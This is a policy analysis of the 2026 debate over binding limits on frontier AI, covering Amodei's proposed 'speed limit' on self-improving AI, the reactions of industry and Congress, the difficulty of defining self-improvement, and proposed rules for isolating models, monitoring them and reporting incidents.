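Amodei published his next essay on 30 November, shortly after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. He asked for mandatory risk assessments, government power to block releases and internal training, evaluators inside every frontier company, and a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) also describes a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which might, for instance, require a company to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

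Anthropic had delayed training its own next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait of this kind. But Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

Other companies have not gone as far as Amodei. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Altman and Musk responded favorably in September to the idea of slowing down, but what their companies then signed was voluntary. So leading developers now disagree openly about a binding limit, whereas in 2024 even Anthropic gave SB 1047 only qualified support.

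Politicians are also divided. Trump has called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Democratic leaders in the House and Senate have joined calls for a law, and Senate leader Chuck Schumer's spokesperson promised in November to make AI a top priority. One of the policy scholars Stanton interviewed expected Trump to veto anything the new Congress passed. An override would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted, so the Democrats would need many Republican votes.

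Specialists still raise the old objection about definitions. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a pause on self-improving AI would cover a programmer who uses an AI agent to speed up training, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 had raised almost the same problem. Some safety advocates hesitate too. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

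Lorica is generally wary of new regulation and considers the chance of an AI catastrophe relatively low. Yet he considers security rules for training the least controversial of the current proposals, and would support requiring companies to isolate their models, monitor for unauthorised activity and report serious incidents. The first two requirements are binding limits. An inspector can check whether a training system is connected to the internet much more easily than they can decide whether a model has begun to improve itself.
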